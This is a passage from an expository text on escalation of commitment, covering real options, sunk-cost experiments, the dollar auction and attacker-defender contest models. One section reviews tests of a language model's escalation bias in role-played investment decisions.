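A financial option is a right, without an obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. A real option applies the same idea to investments such as factories or research, so paying for a pilot buys the right to build the rest. This reasoning applies when investments come in sequence, cannot be reversed, and have uncertain results, conditions that Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, take from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A standard net present value calculation, which adds up expected income and costs, values the conveyor plan at $15,000 because it assumes the company will finish. Options reasoning values it at $25,000, so it favours starting in stages and may approve projects that the standard calculation rejects.

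Adner and Levinthal accept this logic but doubt that companies stop when the calculation assumes they will. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that its holder can look up but not change. A company testing a new technology usually has no such price or deadline, and its own work can change what the technology is worth. If the test goes badly, the engineers can argue that the technology needs another year or would suit different customers. A trial can show that a technology works somewhere but not that it would fail everywhere, which Adner and Levinthal compare to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that no test can prove a hypothesis true.

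The people who run a project also see it differently from the executives who pay for it. Closing one project matters little to an executive who has twenty, but its manager may lose a career over it and may not know what else the company could do with the money. Adner and Levinthal describe an innovative technology firm whose managers kept a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised it should end but that survived for various reasons.

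The conveyor example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the finished system is worth only $80,000. Committing in advance now loses $5,000 on average, while a company that always stops after bad news can expect to gain $15,000. If it stops with probability q after bad news, the plan is worth

−5 + 20q

in thousands of dollars. A company that would stop less than a quarter of the time shouldn't build the pilot. If its directors calculate as though q were 1, they will approve a plan that loses money because of the flexibility they believe they have.

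Adner and Levinthal recommend that firms restrict such projects in advance by fixing goals, setting strict deadlines and limiting which markets or technical methods the team may try. They admit that a team that must stop when it misses its original goal may abandon a valuable discovery it made along the way.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, argue that flexibility should be defined more broadly, to include the freedom to change a project's size or use as well as the freedom to abandon it. They also think that fixing stopping criteria at the start gives up too much, because the criteria reflect only what the firm knew then, and it may have good reason to change them as it learns. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics had treated the conflict between discovery and timely stopping as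 a simple problem of implementation.

Fixed criteria carry less risk when a deployment has a narrow purpose. The company bought its crusher to make road stone, so it could have decided beforehand how hard the stone had to be, with little risk of missing a better use for the machine. McGrath and colleagues have a stronger case against fixed criteria when a new technology has many possible uses. But if a project may change its goal whenever it misses one, nobody ever has to stop it, and the $25,000 valuation depends on there being a point where someone must.

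Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?*, expects escalation mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms. If he is right, governments and regulated companies have the most reason to doubt that they will use a right to stop. The "death row" projects suggest that profit-seeking firms have the problem too, although one anecdote cannot show how common it is. Zardkoohi also argues that when returns are volatile, the best policy is flexible about when to exercise an option, which is a reason to avoid rigid deadlines.

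Better evidence would come from records of what firms did after bad news. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, used a large sample of patents and found that drug companies' research investments fit options reasoning. However, they studied firms' motives for investing in new options, while Adner and Levinthal's doubt is about abandoning old ones. O'Brien (2009) observes that researchers have given far less attention to whether managers use options reasoning when they consider ending an investment.

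### When persisting is sensible

Options reasoning can also justify continuing a project that is losing money. Suppose the crusher will lose $10,000 next year, but there is a 30% chance that the council will approve a nearby road, making the crusher worth $60,000. If the company closes the pit now, it cannot afford to reopen it. Keeping the pit open is worth an expected 0.3 × $60,000 − $10,000, or $8,000, so the company should do so, even though there is a 70% chance that it will lose the $10,000 and gain nothing. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) examined whether managers sometimes continue troubled software projects for this reason. In their experiment, managers from 123 firms recognised and valued the options within a project.

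McGrath and colleagues note that firms keep underperforming investments for longer than the net present value rule would suggest, and that options reasoning often fits firms' choices better. But managers who cannot admit a mistake would also stop late. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the managers were waiting for, how likely they thought it was, and whether they lowered that estimate as time passed. A company that puts the chance of a new road at 30% every year for ten years is probably not updating its forecast.

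McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to sunk costs is rational in many situations because of information, reputation, and limits on money or time. For example, the amount a company has spent on a tunnel may indicate how much rock remains. A builder who abandons half-finished jobs may struggle to win new ones. A company that has spent most of its budget on one machine may be unable to afford a better one, so finishing the first is its best option.

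These reasons are all consistent with the stage-by-stage rule. In each example, past spending matters because it reveals or changes something about the future, and that future gain or loss belongs in the calculation. A manager who uses one of these arguments should be able to name the gain or loss and estimate its size, which requires more than pointing to the $70,000 already spent.

Hong (2018) groups McAfee and colleagues' account of reputation with others in which honouring a sunk cost sends a signal to other people. A manager may gain from persisting while others bear the losses, as with the premier's political risks over Expo 86.

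Past spending can also inform decision makers who have forgotten some of their reasons for beginning a project. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely argue that a high sunk cost then suggests the reasons were good, which makes finishing more attractive. In their experiment, limiting what participants could remember made them more willing to finish projects with high sunk costs. Organisations forget too, especially when the people who approved a project have left. But a large past payment is evidence only that somebody was once optimistic, and their successors would learn more from a written record of the original forecast.

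### Dilemmas and errors

Staw (1981) asked whether the well-known cases of escalation reveal a pattern of errors or are just decisions that turned out badly. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, suggested that much of the earlier research had not studied truly failing projects. Its participants may have faced a dilemma because they could reasonably read the news they received in more than one way.

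Bowen tested this idea with 208 students in an investment task. Students who saw the news as clearly bad stopped investing, while those who found it ambiguous invested more. Students who had a standard for judging results also invested less when performance fell below it. In a laboratory study by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), all participants eventually received bad news, but only those whose earlier news had been ambiguous increased their spending.

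A company can often tell when its best estimate favours stopping a project, even if it never set a standard for failure, and not setting one may itself be a mistake. Bowen therefore goes too far in claiming, as Radzicki and colleagues report, that without a credible standard set in advance, no information can show that a project has failed, so continuing cannot be a decision error.

Managers can estimate the chance of further costs even when the news is ambiguous. When the conveyor company learned about the power supply, nobody could prove that more bills would follow. The break-even point was a 30% chance, so its managers faced a dilemma if they honestly disagreed about whether the chance was 20% or 40%. Continuing was an error if they all put it at 60%.

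## Why people and organisations continue after bad news

Some people continue even when their own estimates favour stopping. Psychologists have mostly studied such decisions in experiments with students. Organisations add pressures that these experiments lack and that are much harder to test.

### Responsibility for the first decision

Staw tested whether people give more to a failing investment when they chose it themselves. He had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* describes the task, which Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) also gave to a language model. Students read ten years of financial results for two divisions and awarded $10 million of research money to one of them. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. To make these students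 feel responsible, Staw had them write their names on every page. Other students inherited the first choice from a predecessor.

Students gave the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification. Cutting the division's funding would mean admitting a bad choice, whereas with more investment the choice might still prove right.

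The students who chose their division may have invested more partly because they had picked the one they thought better, while some of the others had inherited one they would have rejected. But that preference would raise investment after good results as well as bad, so it doesn't explain why the students who chose gave their division more after bad results than after good ones.

The experiment shows only that making the first choice affected the second. It doesn't show that any particular student should have stopped, since a struggling division may be the one that research would help most.

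Later researchers have had trouble reproducing even that. Singer and Singer (*Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, 1986) repeated the condition in which students had chosen a division that then did badly, and saw no escalation. Some students cut the division's funding and others split the money about equally. Białek and colleagues (*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, 2021) tested 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, 2022) revisited Staw's finding and got mixed results. Dhanda and colleagues, who registered their plans in advance, found partial support for it.

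None of these four clearly reproduced the original result. Responsibility may still matter in some versions of the task, but a large, general effect would probably have shown up more reliably.

### Money already spent

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reported ten experiments on whether past spending alone keeps people going. In the simplest, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. They then found that the trips were on the same weekend and that they could not return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

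Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost, but another of their experiments casts doubt on that. They gave 86 students the same two prices but told them a radio station was offering them either trip free. Of these students, 44 (51%) chose the more expensive trip, to Michigan, compared with 54% of those who had paid. Most of those who chose Michigan after paying were therefore probably responding to something other than the sunk cost. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

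The researchers also ran a field experiment with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

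This evidence is modest. The early difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on the usual two-sided test. People who paid $13 also used no more tickets than people who paid $8, although that $5 difference should have mattered more than the $2 difference between $15 and $13. Both discounted groups may have taken the unexpected discount as a sign that the plays weren't worth the full price.

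The difference was much larger in a story about an airline company. Students imagined that, as its president, they had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested building such a plane for $1 million. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

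Arkes and Blumer thought people continue mainly to avoid appearing wasteful. In one of their scenarios, students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a much better press for $10,000. Of the students whose company had bought trucks, 77% accepted the offer, compared with 53% of those whose company had bought a press. Past spending can therefore keep a company from replacing a technology as well as from abandoning one.

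Learning about sunk costs did not seem to help people ignore them. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski problem to 61 students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs earlier that term. About a third chose the $100 trip, roughly the same share as among psychology students who had never studied economics.

### How large the effect is

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. The average sunk-cost effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about whether to continue a project, though the difference was not statistically significant. If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means that the average person with a large sunk cost is keener to continue than about 67%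 of people with a small one or none.

The results varied far more than chance would explain. Roth and colleagues cite a large field experiment in Zambia by Ashraf and colleagues (2010), who sold households a water purification solution at different prices. Households that paid more did not use more of it. In a treasure-hunt computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

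*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers only 20 experiments but reports a large average sunk cost effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. Because the experiments took place in laboratories, they are weak evidence that real technology managers are more prone to the effect than other managers.

Waiting may not weaken the effect either. Roth and colleagues found that it faded with time for purchases such as theatre tickets, but in decisions about continuing a project it was stronger in studies with a long delay between the first decision and the next. In tasks like Staw's, however, participants only read that five years have passed and have not spent that time working on the project.

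### Separating the causes

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains persistence without assuming that people want to save face. People judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

Suppose the quarry company has lost $90,000 on its crusher. For another $10,000 it can drill a test hole with an 8% chance of finding stone worth $100,000. This is a bad bet, because the average return is $8,000 and the hole costs $10,000. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in thousands of dollars. Stopping means a certain loss of $90,000, with a pain of 9.49. Drilling means a 92% chance of losing $100,000 in total, with a pain of 10, and an 8% chance of breaking even, for an average pain of 9.20. A manager who counts from the day the company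 bought the crusher will therefore drill. One who counts only from today will refuse, because drilling will probably lose $10,000 and has only a small chance of gaining $90,000.

If a manager's successor inherits the same running total of losses, loss framing predicts that he will also drill, while self-justification predicts that he won't, because he has no mistake of his own to defend.

Arkes and Blumer's airline story allows a rough test of self-justification. Of the students who imagined being the company's president, 85% said that it should finish the plane, compared with 64% when the company was described as someone else's. Self-justification could explain the 21-point difference, but most students favoured finishing the plane even when they had no part in the project. Davis and Bobko (1986) found that personal responsibility had no effect on persistence when they described the situation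 in positive terms. Responsibility may therefore matter mainly when people already see themselves as losing.

Nearness to completion explains some of what looks like a sunk cost effect. Roth and colleagues note that researchers have often confused the two, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually also nearly finished. In the airline story, the president can get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, while the students with no sunk cost could get only a $1 million plane for the same amount. Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 students agreed to build it, but they would have to spend ten times what the president still had to spend. Neither version tested whether a company that got a nearly finished plane for nothing would complete it.

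Finishing the plane may even have been sensible. A separate group of students estimated its chance of financial success at 41% on average. At those odds, spending $1 million to finish it pays if a successful plane would bring in more than about $2.4 million. Students whose scenario included no prior spending put the chance at 34%, and at those odds a $10 million plane would have to bring in more than $29 million. Someone who ignored sunk costs could therefore reasonably choose to finish the nearly complete plane but not to build one from scratch.

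The desire to finish what has been started should strengthen commitment to supporting work that has an end point, such as a half-built power line, more than to ongoing work such as guarding.

The gap between 41% and 34% is also evidence of optimism. The rival's plane was equally good in both stories, yet students whose company had already spent money thought their own more likely to succeed. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people willing to continue or they became optimistic to justify continuing. Seven percentage points matter only when a decision is close. If success would bring in $2.7 million, finishing for $1 million loses money on average at a 34% chance of success and makes money at 41%. But a deployment that keeps needing more support may face many close decisions, and a small bias could lead people to continue in several of them.

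*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of past effort. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was better on any reasonable view of risk. Most switched, but 23% kept the lottery they had earned. They had no project to finish, and optimism about winning gave them no reason to prefer the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of the effect to people's tendency to value things more once they own them. The rest suggests that past effort itself also influenced some participants' choices.

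### Pressures inside an organisation

Barry Staw and Jerry Ross, who studied Expo 86, sorted the causes of escalation into project, psychological, social and organisational ones. Project causes include high exit costs and benefits that arrive late. Psychological causes include self-justification and loss framing. Social causes involve other people, as when someone wants to save face. Organisational causes include budgets, jobs and internal politics.

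The evidence for these groups of causes is uneven. Evidence for the psychological causes and many of the project causes comes from experiments, because researchers can easily vary who chose a project or how much it has cost. Some experiments cover social causes too. Evidence for organisational causes comes mostly from case studies, including those of Expo 86, Denver International Airport and the Shoreham nuclear power plant. These studies show how pressures built up over the years, which a one-hour experiment can't do. But researchers usually choose such cases because the project went badly. Without similar studies of managers who faced the same pressures and stopped, we can't tell how much the pressures mattered.

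The approver's reputation is one such pressure, as it was for the premier over Expo 86. Public arguments about sunk costs can hide private reasons of this kind. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton, who in 1981 defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. He called stopping it an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators who backed the canal may have had other motives. A politician who wants the jobs a canal brings can talk about waste instead, which listeners may find more persuasive.

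People who propose a project can also create sunk costs on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start more plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licences there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The plan could work even if opponents were rational, because once a company has built most of a plant, finishing it may be the cheaper choice.

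Supporting commitments also create jobs and budgets that depend on them. Suppose the quarry company expands its night guard into a security department of six, whose head now assesses how likely thieves are to return. He may honestly give more weight to an attempted theft than to three quiet months, and he would lose his department if the company closed the pit. Adner and Levinthal describe a similar conflict between project managers and the executives who pay them, but there is little systematic evidence on how strongly such interests affect decisions to continue.

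Often the person who approves support never reviewed the original decision. This would help if self-justification were the main problem, because a newcomer has less to defend. But newcomers may also face a narrower question. Staw's students saw both divisions' results and could move all the money, whereas a security manager at the quarry chooses between a guard and a fence, and nobody asks him whether the stone is worth crushing. He can make a sensible choice and still prolong a project that should end, while the directors assume from the continued spending on security that somebody still thinks the pit is worthwhile. The experiments on responsibility don't test this, because every participant in them makes the whole decision.

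Staw and Hoang (1995) found that American professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after controlling for the players' performance. This fits a sunk cost effect, because an early pick uses up a valuable right to choose. The finding could also be explained by coaches knowing something about the players' ability that the performance statistics missed.

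### Escalation experiments on language models

An organisation might let an AI system make the decision, hoping to avoid these pressures. Barkett and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in 6,500 trials. The table shows how the model responded to bad news. It leaves out trials where the first investment had gone well and trials where the model advised on a plan to switch divisions.

| Model's role | Trials | Response |
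|---|---|---|
| Investor who made the first choice | 500 | Gave the failing division $4.65 million of $20 million on average |
| Investor who inherited the choice | 500 | Gave it $5.18 million on average |
| Adviser to an executive who planned to reinvest in it | 500 | Never supported the plan |
| Executive and assistant, both played by models | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two models deciding as equals | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
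| Executive with a strong personal stake | 2,000 | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

As a lone investor, the model gave a failing division slightly less money when it had made the first investment choice itself, whereas Staw's students gave more. The model may have reasoned well about the two divisions, or it may have recognised a famous experiment from its training data, since at least some of the prompts kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972.

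As adviser, the model rejected every plan to reinvest in a failing division, but this is weak evidence that it could recognise escalation. It also supported only 12.6% of plans to move money out of a failing division. After good results, it supported moving money away from the successful division in 85.8% of trials, although as investor it had given successful divisions most of the money.

The pairs exchanged three rounds of messages before each decision. Barkett and colleagues concluded that discussion between equals can strengthen a bias instead of correcting it. The gap between equal and unequal pairs is large, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share for the consumer products division is 46.2% in one condition and 99.2% in the other, identical to the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 73% across all trials, but the reported overall average is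 48.7%. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed the failing division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on it, his job was at risk, he was going through a divorce and he had a child's college fees to pay. In 97.45% of trials, the model gave that division at least 60% of the money. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The model may also have simply been acting as such an executive would, since his stock options gave him a selfish reason to protect the division.

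This result is less general than it looks from the number of trials. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and about another quarter were exactly 83.60%. Running much the same prompt 2,000 times shows how consistently one model answers it, but tells us little about other situations or models.

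Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *CogBias* by giving three models each problem with and without a feature that might bias the answer. In a group of problems that included sunk costs, the feature shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not report sunk costs separately in those results. Warning the models about bias made their answers to these problems slightly worse, so an instruction to ignore past spending may not be enough.

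These experiments show that a model's advice on whether to continue a project can depend heavily on the role it is given. An organisation that asks a model to review a project should compare its answers in the role of the project's champion and in the role of an outsider. The experiments cannot show whether organisations that deploy AI agents will escalate their own commitments, because that depends on managers with budgets, contracts and reputations at stake. Barkett and colleagues tested only a model that was asked to imagine being such a manager.

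## How attackers and competitors push commitments up

Thieves and business rivals react to what an organisation spends, so the cost of its next step depends partly on their response. In simple models, competitors in an auction where losers also pay can spend more than the prize is worth, while spending in a contest between a defender and an attacker usually settles well below the value of the asset.

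### Bidding for a dollar

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the higher one gets the dollar. Suppose Ann has bid 20 cents and Ben 25. If Ann stops, she loses 20 cents. If she bids 30 cents, she gains 70 cents if Ben stops, but Ben now faces the same choice she did.

Once the bids stand at 45 and 50 cents, the next raise takes their total above a dollar, so the auctioneer will profit whoever wins. When Ann has bid 95 cents and her rival $1, she loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. From then on, the most either bidder can hope for is a smaller loss.

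Each raise adds 10 cents to Ann's own bid. If she plans to raise once more and then quit if Ben doesn't stop, raising pays when the chance that he will stop is above 10%. Her earlier bids don't affect this threshold, so it is the same at 20 cents as at $20. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) used this calculation to explain why raising seems rational at every point.

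The quarry company lost money on its conveyor in much the same way, but its extra costs came from needs it had not foreseen, while Ann's come from Ben, who is following the same rule she is. A 10% chance is plausible at the start but much less so after Ben has answered ten raises in a row. If Ann now puts the chance at 5% and sees no reason for it to improve, raising again is escalation in the strict sense.

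### How two careful bidders would avoid the trap

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how rational bidders with limited budgets would act. The analysis assumes that they cannot make deals or threats, and that neither bids if stopping would leave them just as well off. If each has $2.50 and both know it, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should not bid.

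The reasoning is easier in units of 5 cents, which make the prize 20, each budget 50 and the opening bid 12. It runs backwards from the end:

1. A bid of 50 ends the auction, because nobody can top it. A bidder who has already bid 31 would pay 19 more to win 20, so it is worth doing. From 30 it would cost 20 more, which gains nothing.
2. A bidder who reaches 31 while the rival is at 30 or below has therefore won. The rival can't profitably jump to 50, and the leader would answer any smaller raise by doing so.
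3. Jumping to 31 is worthwhile from 12, because it costs 19 more, but not from 11.
4. An opening bid of 12 therefore wins. If the rival bids anything from 13 to 30, the opener will jump to 31. If the rival starts at 31 or more, he pays more than the prize is worth.

The opener pays 12 units for a prize of 20 and gains 8, or 40 cents. Opening at 11 or less would fail, because the rival could then bid 12 and win.

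Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, give a more general formula. When neither bidder is spiteful, it reduces to this for a prize of s and budgets of b:

opening bid = (b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, so the opening bid is 12. A small change in the budgets can change the opening bid a lot. If each bidder has $2.85, the first should open at 95 cents, but if each has $2.90, 5 cents is enough. People at a party are unlikely to know each other's budgets that precisely, let alone do the calculation.

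O'Neill concluded that the auction exploits some irrationality in the bidders and is not innately a trap. This conclusion depends on his assumptions. Waniek and colleagues report that Leininger (1989) showed rational bidders can escalate if they choose their moves partly at random, and that Demange (1992) showed the same for bidders who are unsure of each other's strength.

Rationality can explain why bidders sometimes overpay, but not why they would overpay on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that expected total payments never exceed the value of the prize in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Rational bidders may sometimes pay $3 between them for a dollar, but if people regularly overpay, something else must be driving them.

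### What real bidders do

Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011). He recommended playing at a party, with a large crowd in high spirits, so his experience is weak evidence of how often careful people overbid.

In *Too Much Invested to Quit*, Teger (1980) studied the game more systematically, in laboratories and classrooms. According to Costanza, bidding almost always went well above $1. People started bidding for various reasons, but their motives became more alike as the bids approached $1. They wanted to win, save face, recover their money or punish the other bidder. Each felt that the other was forcing them to continue and must be crazy, and didn't see that the other was under the same pressure.

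Undergraduates, graduate students and faculty bid in much the same way, and those who bid more than $1 included experts on game theory. Classes of trainee military officers also bid similarly, but the audience cheered the bidders on. These classes asked for more auctions, and their bids went above $1 in two or three in a row.

In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike tested bidding without a crowd. Students who had passed a test on the rules bid anonymously by computer, in groups of four, for 10 Swiss francs. In six of seven groups the highest bid was above 10 francs, and the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. When the same groups played again, only one of the seven went above 10 francs. Among executives with at least seven years' experience, four of seven groups went above 10 francs the first time and three did the second time.

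Another seven groups of students began with an ordinary auction, in which only the winner paid. Their bids were significantly lower, and only two people overbid, each by half a franc or less. The rule that losers pay seems to matter more than the excitement of an auction. But the groups learned little from the ordinary auction, since five of the seven bid above 10 francs when they then played Shubik's version. In further tests, telling people what earlier groups had lost reduced overbidding, but asking them to set themselves a non-binding limit did not.

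The most famous case is much weaker evidence. In a class of about 70 executive MBA students, someone bid $2,000 for a $20 bill. Hafenbrädl and Woike point out that the students did not have to pay the full amount and may have guessed this in advance.

Smaller teams can do somewhat better than individuals. Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, had 16 people bid alone and 32 bid in teams of two, always against one opponent, for a prize worth one euro. The teams bid less on average, and escalation fell with experience. Individuals and teams still bid far more than the researchers' benchmark, in which one side makes the smallest possible bid and the other stays out. That benchmark differs from O'Neill's solution, so the experiment did not test his formula.

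Some of Teger's bidders wanted to punish their opponents, which may be one reason people overpay. Waniek and colleagues show that if two bidders each care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, then in the example with budgets of 50 units ($2.50), one will end up paying $2.50 and the other $1.50, a total of $4 for a dollar. If the spite is milder and both bidders know about it, the auction usually ends after a single bid.

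Spite is more dangerous when only one side knows about it. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015, *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*) found that a strongly spiteful bidder could almost always win the dollar and make an opponent with an equal budget spend most of that budget, if the opponent followed O'Neill's strategy.

Overbidding doesn't prove that people are chasing sunk costs either. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, which is about a similar auction where people pay for every bid, notes that they may also overbid because they like risk or enjoy winning.

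### Protecting an asset from an attacker

When someone guards a quarry, the side that spends more doesn't always win, so the contest is less like an auction. Suppose a defender values an asset at V and spends x protecting it, while an attacker values it at W and spends y trying to take it. The defender keeps it with probability x/(x + y), so a defender who spends three times as much as the attacker has a 75% chance of keeping it. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

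The defender expects to end up with Vx/(x + y) − x, and the attacker with Wy/(x + y) − y. One more dollar of protection raises the defender's chance by about y/(x + y)². He should keep adding protection until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, and the attacker should do likewise, which gives

Vy/(x + y)² = 1 and Wx/(x + y)² = 1

It follows that y/x = W/V, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting this back gives the equilibrium:

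x = V²W/(V + W)² and y = VW²/(V + W)²

The table applies these formulas to a crusher that thieves want to strip for parts, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Worth to company (V) | Worth to thieves (W) | Company spends (x) | Thieves spend (y) | Chance company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 120 | 40 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 360 | 40 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
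| 360 | 120 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 75% |

With equal stakes, each side spends a quarter of the asset's value. With unequal stakes, each spends less than a quarter of its own.

The two sides may take a few rounds to get there. Suppose the crusher is worth $120,000 to the company and $40,000 to the thieves, and the company starts by spending $10,000 a year on protection. The thieves' best reply is to spend $10,000 too. The company then does best to spend about $24,600, and the thieves cut back to $6,800. The company drops to $21,700 and, after a few more adjustments, settles at $22,500. Someone who saw only the first two years might mistake the company's early increase for the start of an arms race.

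The company's spending on protection can grow without limit only if both its stake and the thieves' stake do. If only the company's stake grows, its spending approaches but never exceeds the thieves' stake, W. For example, if thieves stand to gain $40,000, spending $40,000 on protection is enough to make any attack unprofitable. If only the thieves' stake grows, the company's spending peaks at $30,000, when the stakes are equal, and then falls because defending the crusher becomes less worthwhile.

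A growing deployment often raises both sides' stakes. More aircraft at an airfield make it more valuable to its owner and a better target. If both stakes triple, so does spending on protection, as the second and last rows of the table show. Protection spending can also grow faster than the deployment. If the company's stake doubles from $120,000 to $240,000 while the thieves' triples from $40,000 to $120,000, protection spending rises from $22,500 to about $53,300, which raises the support multiplier as well as the total.

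An attacker also reduces what a deployment is worth. With both stakes at $120,000, the company has an even chance of keeping the crusher and pays $30,000 for protection, so it can expect to gain only $30,000 before the cost of installation. If installing the crusher costs $50,000, the company should not do it.

### What the models leave out

Neither model includes cooperation. Ann and Ben could agree that one of them will bid 5 cents and the other nothing, then share the remaining 95. A quarry company could share a guard with its neighbours, or persuade local scrap dealers to refuse stolen cable, which would lower W.

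The models also treat exit too simply. In the auction, a bidder who stops loses exactly her bid, with no exit costs and nothing to sell. In the contest, the company cannot move the crusher, and the thieves cannot rob somebody else. If thieves can easily go elsewhere, a modest fence may be enough for the company, although its neighbours will suffer more thefts.

The equilibrium assumes that neither side sees the other's spending before choosing its own. If the company with a $120,000 stake can instead visibly commit first, it should spend the full $40,000. The thieves then stay away, and the company keeps $80,000, compared with an expected $67,500 in the equilibrium. This works only if the thieves know what they could gain and compare it with the cost.

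People don't always react that way. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes two experiments on whether aggression deters an opponent. The researchers expected aggression to work when the cost of escalating was high and to fail against aggressive opponents when the cost was low. The results supported these predictions at high and low costs but not at a medium cost.

The basic contest also leaves out defences that protect many assets at once. Suppose the company has ten pits, each with a $120,000 crusher and its own gang of thieves who could gain $40,000 there. Ten separate defences would cost $225,000. If the company could instead design one alarm that worked at every pit and cost nothing to install, it would in effect have a $1.2 million stake against each gang's $40,000, and would spend about $37,500 in total. But if a single gang found one way to defeat the alarm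 at every pit, its stake would rise to $400,000 and the company's spending would return to $225,000.

### Which situations fit

The auction fits best when only one competitor can win, the losers can't recover what they spent, and each can see who is ahead and respond. Patent races and lobbying for a single public contract both come close, though a company that loses a patent race keeps some of what it has learned.

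Other common examples fit less well. Hafenbrädl and Woike mention the 2012 US presidential election, in which Barack Obama and Mitt Romney each spent about $1 billion. But the candidate who spends more may still lose, and polling day ends the campaign, so the contest is a better model. They also cite Boston Scientific, which in 2006 outbid Johnson & Johnson for the medical-device maker Guidant and lost almost a third of its share value. Johnson & Johnson had to pay only the costs of taking part, not its losing bid, so this was closer to an ordinary auction.

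The nuclear arms race falls between the two. Costanza compares it to the dollar auction because both superpowers kept paying and neither wanted to quit. He accepts that the prize was much less clear than a dollar, but argues that uncertainty makes a trap more dangerous. A bigger difference is that an arms race has no auctioneer to hand over the prize. Weapons may also have been worth having because they gave some protection, even to the side with fewer of them.

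The contest model suits thieves and guards, or raiders and the troops who defend an airfield, because spending more improves a side's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. Both models can apply to one deployment. The guards and raiders at an airfield are in a contest over aircraft. The war between the governments behind them is more like the auction, because both are spending on it and stopping could mean defeat.

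Both models apply only where someone is trying to win at the organisation's expense. The quarry needed its first power line whether or not there were thieves. Competing companies, including AI developers, may invest heavily because demand is growing and several of them can profit from it. Britain and France built the Concorde airliner as partners and weren't bidding against each other, although Morone and colleagues use it to illustrate the dollar auction. If the two countries continued because they had already spent so much, that was a sunk cost effect.

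## Technology rollouts that needed more infrastructure than planned

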